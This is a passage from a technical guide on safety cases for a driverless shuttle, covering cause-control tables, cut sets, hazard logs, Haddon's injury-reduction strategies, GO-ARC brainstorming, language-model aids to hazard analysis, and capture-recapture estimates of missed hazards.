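| The team considered the cause | A dated record of the options and the reasons for each decision | No record of a review |
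| The cause has a control | A design document, or an inspection of the shuttle | Nothing on the shuttle or in its operation acts on the cause |
| The control is sufficient | Tests, calculations and experience in service | A failed test, or an accident that the control should have prevented |

A cause can have a control even if nobody has considered the cause. Suppose the shuttle's makers buy the basic vehicle from a bus manufacturer, and it comes with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the brake pads are thin. Worn brakes (C5) then have a control on paper, but the shuttle has no driver to see the lamp. Even a short review of C5 would have revealed this. A team may also study a cause carefully and find no feasible control, in which case it has considered the cause but not controlled it.

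A cause can also have a control that is too weak. Before the Tempe crash, a table of Uber's causes and controls would have listed the employee in the driver's seat as the control for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

Suppose a team has reviewed all 200 causes it identified, fitted controls for 180, and shown by testing that the controls for 150 are good enough. The team could then say it has "addressed" 100, 90 or 75 per cent of the causes, depending on what the word means, so the safety case should report the three figures separately.

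### Filling in the table

The team can carry out the check with a cause-control table, which has one row for each identified cause:

1. Copy every cause from the hazard analysis into the table, and note which version of the design the analysis covered.
2. Ask whether the cause can be removed, and write down every idea, including those the team expects to reject.
3. Ask how the shuttle could detect and manage the cause, and what staff could do about it.
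4. Record a decision and a reason for each candidate, with the date and the names of the people who took part.
5. Flag every empty cell and give it to someone to fill.

Removing causes comes before managing them, partly because a team with a workable guard has little reason to look for a redesign. The Department of Defense requires a project to record potential measures and estimate how much each would reduce the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues advise considering effectiveness and feasibility while listing the measures, because this simplifies the later argument about which are reasonably practicable.

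| Cause | Could it be removed? | How could it be detected and managed? | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: low sun blinds the cameras | Fit cameras that the sun cannot blind; stop the service in low sun | Software that detects glare and stops the shuttle | Test the new cameras. Keep the glare software until the results are in. Reject the timetable change, because passengers might walk home along the same road |
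| C2: the long-range sensor fails | None found, because any sensor can fail | Limit the speed to 20 km/h after a failure | Adopt the speed limit, because the short-range sensors are sufficient at 20 km/h |
| C3: the detector misses a partly hidden pedestrian | Run on a closed track | Slow to 20 km/h beside parked cars; retrain the detector to make misses rarer | Reject the track, because the route has to use public streets. Adopt the other two |
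| C4: the map shows an old kerb line | Find the kerb with sensors alone | Slow to 20 km/h where the stored kerb and the camera images disagree; check the route each morning | Postpone removal until the camera tests finish, because it would make the shuttle depend more on its cameras. Adopt the other two |
| C5: the brakes are worn | None found, because the shuttle needs friction brakes to hold it on hills | Test the brakes before each trip; compare commanded and actual deceleration | Adopt both, because wear can build up between services |

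An empty cell may mean that nobody looked, whereas "none found" records that people did, with a reason beside it that a later reader can dispute. Suppose the first meeting ran out of time before reaching C5, and the software engineers assumed that the maintenance staff would deal with the brakes. The empty row would expose that assumption, and a simple program could find such rows among thousands.

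A program cannot judge whether a reason is good, and a tired team could type "none found" in every removal cell. An independent reviewer can guard against this by reading rows at random, then reading the rest if any of those rows is careless. If 10 of 200 rows are careless, a sample of 20 has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 40 has a 90 per cent chance.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides the causes. In the invented retraining results, the detector missed people behind parked cars, bus shelters and other pedestrians. If C3 is a single row, slowing down beside parked cars fills it. If the team splits C3 into three rows, the same control leaves two empty, and the share of causes with a recorded review falls from five out of five to five out of seven, although the shuttle has not changed. The team should therefore split a cause whenever a candidate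 control would work for only part of it.

The team also has to update the table as controls change. Bloomfield and colleagues expect teams to find more controls later in a system's life, and to remove or replace some that prove ineffective. They also warn that controls can conflict. For example, a rule that stops the shuttle at once when it detects glare could conflict with a rule that forbids stopping on a railway crossing. The team would miss this conflict by reading one row at a time, so it also has to compare the adopted controls with one another.

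### Causes that act together

So far, each of the five causes could produce the hazard by itself. Suppose the makers use the long-range sensor, which covers the area straight ahead, as a backup. It detects a pedestrian in the shuttle's path whom the camera detector has missed (C3) and a footpath that builders have extended into the road (C4). C3 and C4 can then produce the hazard only if the sensor has failed (C2). Low sun can still cause the hazard by itself, because the shuttle may drift towards people at its side, outside the sensor's view. Worn brakes can also still cause it by themselves.

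Analysts describe such a design by its minimal cut sets. Each one is a smallest combination of causes that together suffice to produce the hazard. They usually derive the sets from a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. The shuttle now has four sets:

{C1}, {C2, C3}, {C2, C4}, {C5}

If the makers could remove C1, C2 and C5, they would break every path to the hazard, because each set contains at least one of those causes. A team that checked only the paths could then stop without discussing partly hidden pedestrians or the old kerb line.

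C3 and C4 still need a recorded review. CH1.6 covers all potential controls, including one for C3 that the team does not need today. The table shows that the makers can't remove C2, because any sensor can fail. If they wrongly believed they had removed it, both of the longer paths could still lead to the hazard, and nobody would have considered a further control. C3 may also contribute to a different hazard, such as the shuttle closing its doors on someone.

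The cut sets may also be wrong. Suppose the long-range sensor is not working on one trip in 1,000, and the retrained detector misses one partly hidden pedestrian in 20. If the two failures are independent, both miss the pedestrian in one encounter in 20,000. But a parked car that hides a child from the cameras can also hide her from the long-range sensor. If this happens in only one in ten of the detector's misses, both fail in about one encounter in 200, which is 100 times as often. C3 would then be a cut set by itself, and someone is likely to notice this when reviewing C3.

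Cut sets are still useful because they show whether the adopted controls act on every path to the hazard. A team with controls for C2, C3 and C4 has filled three of its five rows but has not addressed {C1} or {C5}. Those two sets should also get the strongest controls, because either cause alone is enough to produce the hazard.

### Three rows and one monitor

The controls for C2, C3 and C4 all slow the shuttle to 20 km/h. Suppose one monitor computer runs all three.

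| Cause | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| C2 | Slows the shuttle when the long-range sensor fails |
| C3 | Slows the shuttle beside parked cars |
| C4 | Slows the shuttle where the stored kerb and the camera images disagree |

The rows are full, but a single fault in the monitor disables all three controls. Suppose that a monitor, like the glare guard with yearly tests, is out of action 5 per cent of the time. Sharing a monitor then increases the risk from {C2, C3}. Slowing down for either cause would break that path beside a parked car, so the path stays open only when both controls are missing. This happens 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05) with two independent monitors, and 5 per cent of the time, or 20 times as often, with one shared monitor. Sharing does not change the average risk from a cause that is dangerous by itself, because its control is missing 5 per cent of the time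 either way.

To find such dependence, the team can add a column for what each control needs to work, such as a computer, a power supply or a sensor. Sorting the table by this column brings the three rows together. The team should then add "the monitor fails unnoticed" to the list of causes and review it like any other. One possible control is a regular signal from the monitor to the brakes, which stop the shuttle if they no longer receive it. In the development process that Hawkins and colleagues assume, engineers look for common causes of failure throughout and write safety requirements to deal with them.

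### The check in a safety case

Hawkins and colleagues provide an argument pattern, a reusable outline of claims, for potentially hazardous failures at each tier of the design. One branch holds that the makers have identified the failures correctly. The other makes a separate claim for each failure, that its mitigations deal with it sufficiently, and supports this with two smaller claims. For the shuttle's C1, the branch would read:

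- Mitigations sufficiently address the blinding of the cameras by low sun.
  - The makers have put mitigations in place for it.
  - Those mitigations are sufficient.

This structure prevents a writer from using the existence of the glare software as proof that it works, but it includes no claim that the makers considered other controls. A safety case could follow the pattern for all five causes and never mention the new cameras. The makers should therefore add a claim that they reviewed every identified cause for potential controls, with the cause-control table as evidence.

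In the pattern, the evidence that a control is "in place" can be a justification of the design, a limit on how the system operates or a new safety requirement. But a requirement may exist before anyone has written the software to meet it. Hawkins and colleagues address this in another part of the safety case, where the makers have to verify that the system meets its requirements.

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, combine these steps in a pattern for writing safety arguments. They had observed that such arguments are often too abstract, for instance when they offer an entire fault tree as evidence for one claim. Their pattern follows the reasoning of the hazard analysis. For a fault tree, the writer takes one minimal cut set at a time, names the design change that deals with it, and shows that the team identified the requirements for that change,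 implemented them and verified the result.

The example is a controller for train doors. One unwanted event is the train departing with its doors open. One minimal cut set for this event combines a faulty optical encoder, which measures the door's position, with faulty infrared sensors. The design change is to fit robust sensors. Another branch of the argument starts from a single failure, in which the controller calculates the wrong door position. Robust sensors, fault detection in the controller and a wiring check during assembly all help to deal with this failure. Robust sensors therefore appear in two branches, so counting controls branch by branch would count them twice.

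The pattern has some gaps as a check on causes. It concentrates on cut sets with comparatively high probabilities, so a cause that appears only in an improbable set might get no argument. Its wording can also overstate a control. Gleirscher and Carlan label the branch for the door sensors as "eliminating" a cut set, although their method also accepts a reduction in its failure rate. Robust sensors can still fail, so they do not remove the cause in the terms of CH1.6. Gleirscher and Carlan also leave out common-cause failures for simplicity, while noting that variants of the analysis techniques can cover them. The shuttle's makers could therefore present seemingly sound arguments for C2, C3 and C4 in this form without revealing that all three controls run on one computer.

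Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern with 18 master's students, who worked in groups of three on anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision avoidance and the train doors. Four of the six groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own analyses. This suggests that trained people can follow it, but the trial did not measure whether the pattern helped them find missing controls.

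Bloomfield and colleagues accept four types of evidence for CH1.6, and these support different claims:

| Evidence | What it can show for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Minutes of review meetings | Who discussed C3, when, and which options they raised |
| Lists of potential controls, with a review of feasibility and practicality | That the team named a closed track as an option for C3, and why it rejected the idea |
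| Simulation results | How often slowing down beside parked cars prevents a simulated collision |
| Feedback from service | Whether the control works on real streets, and whether the team overlooked a better one |

The minutes and lists are the direct evidence for the check. Simulations and feedback mainly help show whether a control is sufficient. None of the four shows that engineers have fitted a control to the shuttle, which is reasonable because CH1.6 covers only potential controls. The makers need separate evidence, such as an inspection, to show that a control has been fitted.

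### What the hazard log has to keep

Projects differ in whether they keep a record of the controls they rejected. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that only implemented controls will eventually stay in the hazard log. Nobody can then mistake a proposed control for one installed on the vehicle, and a reviewer can take the log to the depot and look for each control. But the log won't show whether anyone considered, for example, cameras that the sun cannot blind. To find that out, the reviewer would have to find the old minutes and lists.

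The Department of Defense requires a project's tracking system to record both the measures the project identified and those it selected. Suppose the makers reject the new cameras because of their price, and the price halves three years later. A reviewer with both lists can see that the reason no longer holds and reopen the decision. A reviewer with only a log of implemented controls would see the glare software but not the rejected cameras.

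The military standard's minimum does not include causes. It covers hazards, accidents, risk assessments, measures, status, verification and acceptance of risk. A project could meet it by listing a dozen measures against "the shuttle fails to keep clear of people" without showing which of them acts on worn brakes. Another task in the standard, which applies only if the contract specifies it, adds the causal factor, a history of changes, and a link from each measure to the hardware design or software release it belongs to.

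Under British defence guidance, a hazard log records more than Bloomfield and colleagues expect, although they wrote their templates for a British defence customer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, the log should show how the project evaluated each hazard, how much risk remains, and either recommendations for further action or formal acceptance of the hazard. Projects label closed hazards "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and the shuttle's makers could use the same labels for causes. Under the Ministry's procedure, a project safety committee regularly reviews the log's outstanding issues. For the shuttle, these should include any empty row.

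NASA connects causes to controls most closely. Its *Safety Review Process* (2015), which covers equipment for the International Space Station, uses a report for each hazard that lists the causes, the controls, the method of verifying the controls, and the status. Providers submit these reports in three phases. At the preliminary design review, they concentrate on causes and controls. By the critical design review, they have settled how to verify each control, and in the last phase they report the results. If a design change makes a first-phase report unnecessary, the provider must explain why before deleting it.

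The chair of NASA's safety review panel can approve or defer a single cause as well as a whole report. For the shuttle, a panel working this way could accept the controls for C2 and defer C5 until it had seen the brake tests. Any verification still open in the last phase goes into a tracking log under the number of its cause and control. The chair may then sign the report, but NASA withholds flight approval until the verification is complete, except for checks that are part of normal start-up in orbit. NASA's *Payload Safety Program* (2020) uses the same kind of log for other payloads.

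A NASA hazard report makes it easy to check that each cause has a verified control. But NASA does not mention rejected controls in its definition of the report, so a provider could complete a report with the first workable control that came to mind for each cause.

| Record | A later reviewer can check | The reviewer may not find |
|---|---|---|
| Log of implemented controls (Bloomfield and colleagues) | Whether each listed control is on the vehicle | Rejected options and the reasons |
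| Minimum tracking system (Department of Defense) | Which measures the project identified and which it selected | The cause each measure acts on |
| The same with the optional task | Both of these, for each version of the design | Reasons for rejection, unless the project adds them |
| Hazard report (NASA) | Whether each cause has a control, and whether its verification is complete | Rejected options |

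The shuttle's makers can combine these features at little cost, because most of the information is already in the cause-control table. Their log entry for the old kerb line might read:

| Field | Entry for C4 |
|---|---|
| Cause | The map shows an old kerb line |
| Design version | Map software release 3.2 |
| Adopted | Slow to 20 km/h where the stored kerb and the camera images disagree; check the route each morning |
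| Postponed | Find the kerb with sensors alone. Reconsider when the camera tests for C1 finish |
| Shared equipment | Monitor computer, also used for C2 and C3 |
| Verification | Load a map with the kerb one metre out of place and confirm that the shuttle slows. Not yet done |
| Owner | Head of mapping |

The version number matters as much as the decision, because the head of mapping has to reopen the entry if release 3.3 changes how the shuttle uses the stored kerb, even if the old verification succeeded.

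## Finding controls that the list of causes does not suggest

Even a full cause-control table has no row for the soft front or for the more reliable components that Bloomfield and colleagues mention. Better electrical connectors throughout the shuttle would make the long-range sensor fail less often (C2), and would also prevent faults in the steering, the doors and equipment nobody has analysed. Other measures keep people out of the vehicle's way, or lessen the harm when every other control has failed, without making any cause less frequent.

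### Speed, mass, soft surfaces and separation

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the shuttle, which takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². From 20 km/h it stops in about 8 metres. From 30 km/h it needs nearly 16 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Even if the shuttle never brakes, the collision is milder at the lower speed.

Lower mass helps a pedestrian much less. In a simple model, the front of the vehicle carries the person along, so a vehicle of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* brings a person of mass *m* to a speed of *vM*/(*M* + *m*). At 20 km/h, a shuttle of 3,000 kg brings a 75 kg person to 19.5 km/h, and a shuttle of half that mass still brings them to 19.0 km/h. Mass matters more for a small delivery robot. At the same speed, a 60 kg robot brings the person to 8.9 km/h and a 30 kg robot to 5.7 km/h.

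A soft surface spreads the change of speed over a longer distance. If the front gives way by a distance *d* in an impact at speed *v*, the average acceleration of the body is about *v*²/2*d*. At 20 km/h this is about 31 times gravity for a front that yields by 5 centimetres, and about 8 times for one that yields by 20. People can survive large forces under the right conditions. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes how the researcher John Stapp, strapped into a seat, slowed from 632 mph to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 21 times gravity, without permanent injury. A pedestrian has no straps and may hit their head on the road, so a soft front would make injuries less severe but would not prevent them all.

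Separation can prevent the collision altogether. If the route runs a metre further from the footpath, a half-metre sideways error no longer brings the shuttle near anyone standing there, whether low sun or an old map caused the error.

### How a full table can leave them out

The wording of each row directs the team's attention to one cause. Engineers who discuss an old kerb line (C4) will think of maps and cameras, and the person who designs the bodywork may not be at the meeting.

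Comparing controls row by row also makes broad measures look less effective than they are. Suppose each of the five causes leads to two injuries per 100,000 hours. A control designed for one cause prevents 90 per cent of the injuries from that cause, or 1.8. A soft front prevents 30 per cent of the injuries from every cause, which is only 0.6 in each row but 3.0 in total, more than any of the single-cause controls.

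The soft front prevents fewer injuries once the makers have fitted all five specific controls. Those controls leave 1.0 injury per 100,000 hours, of which the soft front prevents 0.3. But if unlisted causes add another 2.0, the soft front also prevents 0.6 of those, and the specific controls may prevent none.

Haddon (1970) similarly argued in *Why the Issue Is Loss Reduction Rather than Only Crash Prevention* that the most important causes of crashes need not determine which countermeasures come first. Baker and Haddon gave the examples of airbags and well-designed guardrails, which can save lives whether a crash starts with a drunk driver, a burst tyre, failed brakes or an icy road.

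### Haddon's ten strategies

In 1970, William Haddon, a US physician who led NHTSA and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published a list of ten strategies for reducing injuries. He developed it in a 1973 paper, *Energy Damage and the Ten Countermeasure Strategies*. The list is based on the physical process behind most injuries, in which energy reaches the body in an amount or at a rate that the body cannot withstand. A designer can therefore look for ways to intervene at each stage, from the creation of the energy to the treatment of the injured person.

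In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon extended the list to dangers of all kinds, including germs and poisons. He used "hazard" for the thing that does the damage. For the shuttle, this is the energy of the moving vehicle, not its failure to keep clear of people. The table shortens the 1980 wording.

| Strategy | Possible measure for the shuttle | Did the cause-by-cause review find it? |
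|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Do not run a shuttle on this street | In part: stop the service in low sun (C1) |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Limit the speed to 20 km/h at all times | In part: temporary limits for C2, C3 and C4 |
| 3. Prevent its release | Lock the wheels at a stop until the space in front is empty | No |
| 4. Modify the rate or location of its release | Add an emergency brake that a bumper contact triggers | In part: checks on the existing brakes (C5) |
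| 5. Separate it from people in time or space | Run on a closed track, or keep further from the footpath | In part: the closed track (C3) |
| 6. Put a physical barrier between them | Install railings beside the busiest footpaths | No |
| 7. Modify its basic qualities | Fit a soft front without sharp edges | No |
| 8. Make people more resistant to damage | None practical for pedestrians | No |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Call an ambulance automatically after a collision | No |
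| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Pay for the injured person's treatment and rehabilitation | No |

The review of causes had only partly covered four of Haddon's ten strategies. But his list would be a poor replacement for that review, because nothing in it would lead a team to the idea of finding the kerb with sensors alone. That idea depends on knowing that the shuttle uses a stored map. Haddon described the list as an aid to thinking, not a formula for choosing measures in a particular case. He also noted that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact cause. For example, insulation protects people from an electric wire whatever their reason for touching it.

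Working through a list of ten strategies does not guarantee a good idea for each one. In *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls*, Jensen, Patton and colleagues (2005) had undergraduate safety students look for examples of the first nine strategies in materials handling, mainly in a textbook chapter. The students found many engineering measures and rules for behaviour, but had difficulty with the ninth strategy, which concerns the response after damage has begun. The exercise had no comparison group working without the list, so it shows that students could use the list but not that it helped them find more examples.

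One of their examples shows that controls under the same strategy can differ in strength. A company can limit a forklift truck's speed with a rule or with a device that caps it. Both belong under the second strategy, but a driver can ignore the rule.

Jensen argues in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* that an ambulance call belongs in a hazard analysis, because risk includes severity and a quick response can make an injury less severe. He also separates the strategies from their order of priority. Elimination comes first, five engineering strategies share second place, and three administrative strategies, including recovery after an incident, share third. A team using his scheme would consider railings, a lower speed and a soft front together instead of stopping at the first one that seemed workable.

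### The GO-ARC technique

Hospitals have a similar problem. After an accident, staff may spend weeks analysing what went wrong and then have little help in finding solutions. Generating Options for Active Risk Control, or GO-ARC, is a brainstorming technique for finding them. It is part of *The Active Risk Control (ARC) Toolkit* (2011). Alan Card developed the technique and is also the lead author of both studies described below.

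The participants start with a finished risk assessment and work through five prompts, each with a definition and examples. They write down the options that each prompt brings to mind. Judging the options is a separate task, and the toolkit has other tools for it.

| Prompt | What the participants look for | Possible idea for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Ways to remove the danger or the people exposed to it, transfer the risk, or stop the activity | End the route before the crowded shopping street |
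| Design controls | Barriers, failsafe designs and other measures that do not rely on people doing the right thing | Railings beside the busiest footpaths |
| Administrative controls | Policies, procedures and training | A steward outside the school at closing time |
| Detection and situational awareness | Ways to notice trouble in time to prevent or reduce harm | A strip in the bumper that detects contact |
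| Preparedness | A response with people and equipment ready | A crew with lifting gear near the route |

The first three prompts are also the levels of a common ranking of controls, from strongest to weakest. The other two concern problems that have begun or are likely to begin, so they can help a team find controls it would miss by considering each cause separately.

*Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC)* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2013) reports a pilot study that compared the options people produced before and after they used the technique. The participants worked in a group and included highly experienced healthcare risk managers. The number, strength, variety and novelty of their options all improved, but the pilot had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of the technique's prompts from the effect of practice.

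Card, Simsekler and colleagues (2014), in *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique*, then ran a randomised experiment online. They recruited people involved in healthcare risk management or patient safety, and other healthcare workers who might have to help investigate an accident. Everyone first brainstormed controls for a case in which a patient died after a nurse, interrupted three times, added a drug to a drip twice. The second case was the suicide of a patient who had walked out of a psychiatric unit behind a member of staff. For this case, the control group brainstormed again, while the other group read a short description of GO-ARC and the ranking of controls and then used the prompts. Neither group had a time limit.

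Of the 75 people who finished, 65 gave usable answers, 41 in the control group and 24 in the GO-ARC group. Two members of the research team independently classified each option as an elimination, design or administrative control, and settled disagreements by discussion. They ignored repeated ideas and comments that would not directly reduce risk.

| Average per participant | Control group, first case | Control group, second case | GO-ARC group, first case | GO-ARC group, second case |
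|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination options | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| Design options | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Administrative options | 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.71 | 7.42 |
| Share that were not administrative | 18% | 12% | 10% | 29% |

With the prompts, participants wrote an average of 10.5 options, about three of which were elimination or design options. In the first case, the same group had written an average of 4.1 options, and fewer than half of the participants had thought of any stronger option. The difference between the groups' changes was statistically significant.

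The result is promising, but the scoring favoured the technique. The GO-ARC group had just read the ranking that the researchers used to score the answers, and three of the technique's five prompts were the names of the scoring categories. People asked for design controls will probably suggest more of them. The experiment cannot show whether the full technique works better than a one-line reminder to think of all three categories. The researchers also did not score detection and preparedness separately, so the results do not show how much those two prompts helped.

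The scores also measured the type of each control, not its quality. The researchers counted having the pharmacy mix all drugs for drips as elimination because it transfers the risk to someone else, but a pharmacist can also make a mistake. They also counted closing a hospital's psychiatric services as elimination, although patients could then no longer get psychiatric care there.

The uneven group sizes are another reason for doubt, because if more people abandoned the longer GO-ARC task, those who finished may have been unusually motivated. The direct comparison also covered only one case, with people working alone. Card and colleagues acknowledge that better options may never be put into practice, and that hospitals tend to carry out the strongest recommendations least often. In an earlier hospital project on pressure sores, staff using the wider toolkit produced 12 options and put 11 into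 their action plan, including all seven that were not administrative. This shows that staff can accept stronger options, but it is only one case, and the plan does not show whether those options reduced harm.

### Engineers and language models

Card and colleagues had not tested GO-ARC outside healthcare, although they saw no obvious reason why it should not work elsewhere. They attributed the problem in hospitals to healthcare workers' lack of training in designing robust solutions. Engineers receive this training, so they may benefit less from GO-ARC. A team building a shuttle would probably suggest more than one design control for every ten procedures even without prompts.

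Engineers may overlook other kinds of controls. A team of software and sensor specialists might think of many ways to detect a pedestrian but not of railings or lifting gear. The prompts on detection and preparedness might help them more than the prompt on design, but the healthcare results don't show whether this is so. To test whether the prompts help engineers, researchers could give several engineering teams the same hazard analysis, have half of the teams use the prompts, and ask independent reviewers to count the new, workable controls without knowing which team suggested them.

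Language models can also suggest controls, but most published tests concern earlier steps. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several of them. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's hazard analysis responses. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP studies and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA analysis. Today's models are much stronger than ChatGPT-4, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do. None of these results measures whether a model helped engineers find controls they would have missed.

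*SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment assisted by language models. *ARGOS* (2026) addresses robots that take open-ended spoken or written instructions. Earlier aids usually start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift", but these robots have no complete list, so *ARGOS* proposes combining attributes instead. It generates safety requirements, not controls.

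Siddique is mainly concerned with how a model's draft affects the people who review it. They may adopt the draft's way of dividing up the problem, spend most of their time checking what it found, and doubt their own ideas if it did not mention them. Managers may also cut the time for analysis because the draft took only minutes. In Siddique's theory these four effects multiply, so if each left people with 80 per cent of their ability to find problems, together they would leave 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

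The theory draws on automation research and on experiments in other fields. In one experiment, AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was poorly suited to. Siddique has not tested the theory on safety engineers. A very good draft could contain more useful controls than a team working alone would find, even if it narrowed the team's thinking.

The shuttle's makers can get most of the benefit of a model and avoid much of this risk by writing their own list of controls before reading the model's. Siddique describes two arrangements that would allow this. In one, people finish their own analysis before asking the model what they missed. In the other, people and the model work separately and a lead analyst combines the results. If the team also recorded who or what had suggested each control, it could learn whether the model was adding anything.

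### A check for each hazard

Besides reviewing the causes, the makers can take each hazard, assume that every listed control has failed, and ask what would still reduce the harm. For the shuttle, they imagine it running along the kerb at 30 km/h with a person in its path and no braking.

Haddon's division of an accident into the periods before, during and after the event helps organise the search. The team works through each period using Haddon's strategies or the GO-ARC prompts, and writes down each measure along with what it needs to work.

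| Period | Measure | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Permanent speed limit of 20 km/h | Motor gearing that cannot drive the shuttle faster on level ground |
| Before contact | Railings beside the busiest footpaths | Regular repair |
| During contact | Soft front | Material that has not hardened with age |
| During contact | Emergency brake triggered by the bumper | Its own wiring, and brake pads separate from the worn ones (C5) |
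| After contact | Shuttle stays still until someone has checked underneath it | A lock on the motor and a person who can reach the shuttle |
| After contact | Automatic call for an ambulance | A phone connection and battery power |

The last column shows whether a measure relies on the same equipment as the listed controls, such as the shared monitor computer. Gearing does not rely on that computer, so it would still limit the speed on level ground if the computer failed, though not on a steep hill.

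The makers also have to check these measures for new hazards, since people may climb over railings and then have no quick way off the road.

The team should record the results under the hazard, including prompts that produced no controls, such as the prompt to look for ways to make pedestrians more resistant to injury.

The team has to search for controls separately for each hazard, because a soft front and a lower driving speed will not help a passenger caught in the shuttle's doors. For that hazard, the team might assume that the door sensor and its backup have both failed, and think of soft door edges, a motor too weak to crush an arm, and a handle that lets another passenger pull the doors apart.

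## How much hazard analyses miss

The shuttle's makers will look for controls for a passenger caught in the doors only if somebody has listed that hazard, and for controls for a cause only if somebody has identified that cause. If a hazard has 50 possible causes and the analysts have identified 40, a cause-control table with no empty cells covers only 80 per cent of them. The value of the cause-by-cause check therefore depends on what share of the causes analysts usually find.

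### Credible causes and reasonable means

CH1.5 covers only credible causes, so a team may justify leaving some causes out. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the team to use all reasonable means to find the rest, but not to prove that it has found them all. Proof would require a full list of causes to check against, and a team that had one would not need the analysis.

The suggested methods include simulation, as well as reviews during design and at fixed points after deployment. If nobody knows how often a learned component fails in a certain way, the team can assume the worst case, and would then have no grounds for dismissing the failure as too rare to be credible.

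Analysts can exclude a hazard as "not credible" because of a mistaken belief. Before the explosion at Shell Moerdijk, an analyst could have cited the outdated catalyst tests to exclude a runaway reaction, even though, according to Leveson, the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations. The shuttle's makers should therefore record the fact behind each exclusion, such as "no pedestrians on the bridge, because it has no footpath". If the council builds a footpath, somebody can find the entry and reopen it.

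### Safeguards missing from the worksheet

Most studies of missed items count hazards or causes, but Mukharror, Wibawa and colleagues (2025) counted controls in *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies*. They took 16 HAZOP studies of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia and compared the safeguards in each worksheet with those on the plant's engineering drawings. The safeguards included ordinary process controls, alarms that require a person to act, automatic safety functions, and mechanical protection such as pressure relief valves.

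The worksheets listed about 12 to 83 per cent of the safeguards, according to the figures in a 2026 follow-up, *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues). Completeness varied with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It tended to improve when teams revalidated a study.

The drawings are a firm standard, because a relief valve either appears on them or does not. But they show only safeguards engineers have already designed, whereas CH1.6 also covers potential controls that nobody has drawn. A low score does not prove that the team was unaware of a safeguard, since they may have known about it and not written it down. The omission still matters, because an engineer who wants to remove an alarm years later may look in the worksheet for its purpose and find nothing.

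The shuttle's makers can run the same check on their own table. They would list everything in the wiring diagrams and software that slows or stops the shuttle or gives a warning, then look for each item in the table. This would show how carefully the team had recorded the existing controls, though it would not suggest new ones.

### Eight teams and one drawing

For the follow-up, Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a pressure vessel on an oil and gas installation. The teams' experience ranged from 4 to 19 years. Three process safety experts, working from an industry standard's list of what can go wrong with pressure vessels, agreed on 54 valid scenarios. Each team found 13 to 19 of them, or 24 to 35 per cent, and the average was 29 per cent.

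The teams tended to miss the same things. The researchers grouped the scenarios into 18 kinds, each pairing an abnormal condition with a possible cause. All eight teams considered a blocked outlet that raises the pressure. There were eight kinds that no team considered, including overpressure from thermal expansion, leaks from erosion, and leaks from corrosion, which is not an unusual cause.

To score, each worksheet had to include both the cause and the consequence in full, so some of the gap may come from terse writing. The experts also had the standard's list to work from, which may have given them an advantage. If so, a good checklist is an easy way to find more causes, at least for pressure vessels. For a driverless shuttle, though, a checklist from crewed vehicles would omit causes that only a learned component can produce.

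### Estimating what two teams both missed

The makers of a new vehicle have no complete list of causes to check their analysis against, but they can estimate how many they missed by having two teams analyse the vehicle separately and comparing the results. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

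Suppose one team finds 40 causes, the other finds 30, and 24 causes are on both lists. The first team has found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80 per cent. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the causes, the first team has found about 80 per cent of those too, so its 40 causes are 80 per cent of 50. In general, if the teams find *N*₁ and *N*₂ causes and share *N*₁₂, the estimated total is:

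*N* ≈ *N*₁*N*₂/*N*₁₂ = 40 × 30/24 = 50

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different causes, so the estimate is that both missed four.

The estimate is uncertain, especially when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a formula for the average number of items that both searchers missed:

average missed = (*N*₁ − *N*₁₂ + 1)(*N*₂ − *N*₁₂ + 1)/(*N*₁₂ − 2)

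In the example, this gives an average of 17 × 7/22 = 5.4 missed causes, and their companion formula gives a standard deviation of 3.6, so anywhere from two to nine missed causes would be unsurprising. The formulas are exact when each searcher stops at a number of causes fixed in advance. For teams that look for every cause, they are a close approximation if the lists are long. With short lists, they give little guidance. If two teams each found four causes and three were the same, the simple estimate would be a third of a missed cause, while Webster and Kemp's formula would give an average of four, with no finite standard deviation.

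*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the simple estimate to a real project in which two companies were competing for a British defence contract to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on the related safety tasks. A safety auditor compared their hazard logs midway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first result, compared them again at the end.

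| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by the first company | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by the second company | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
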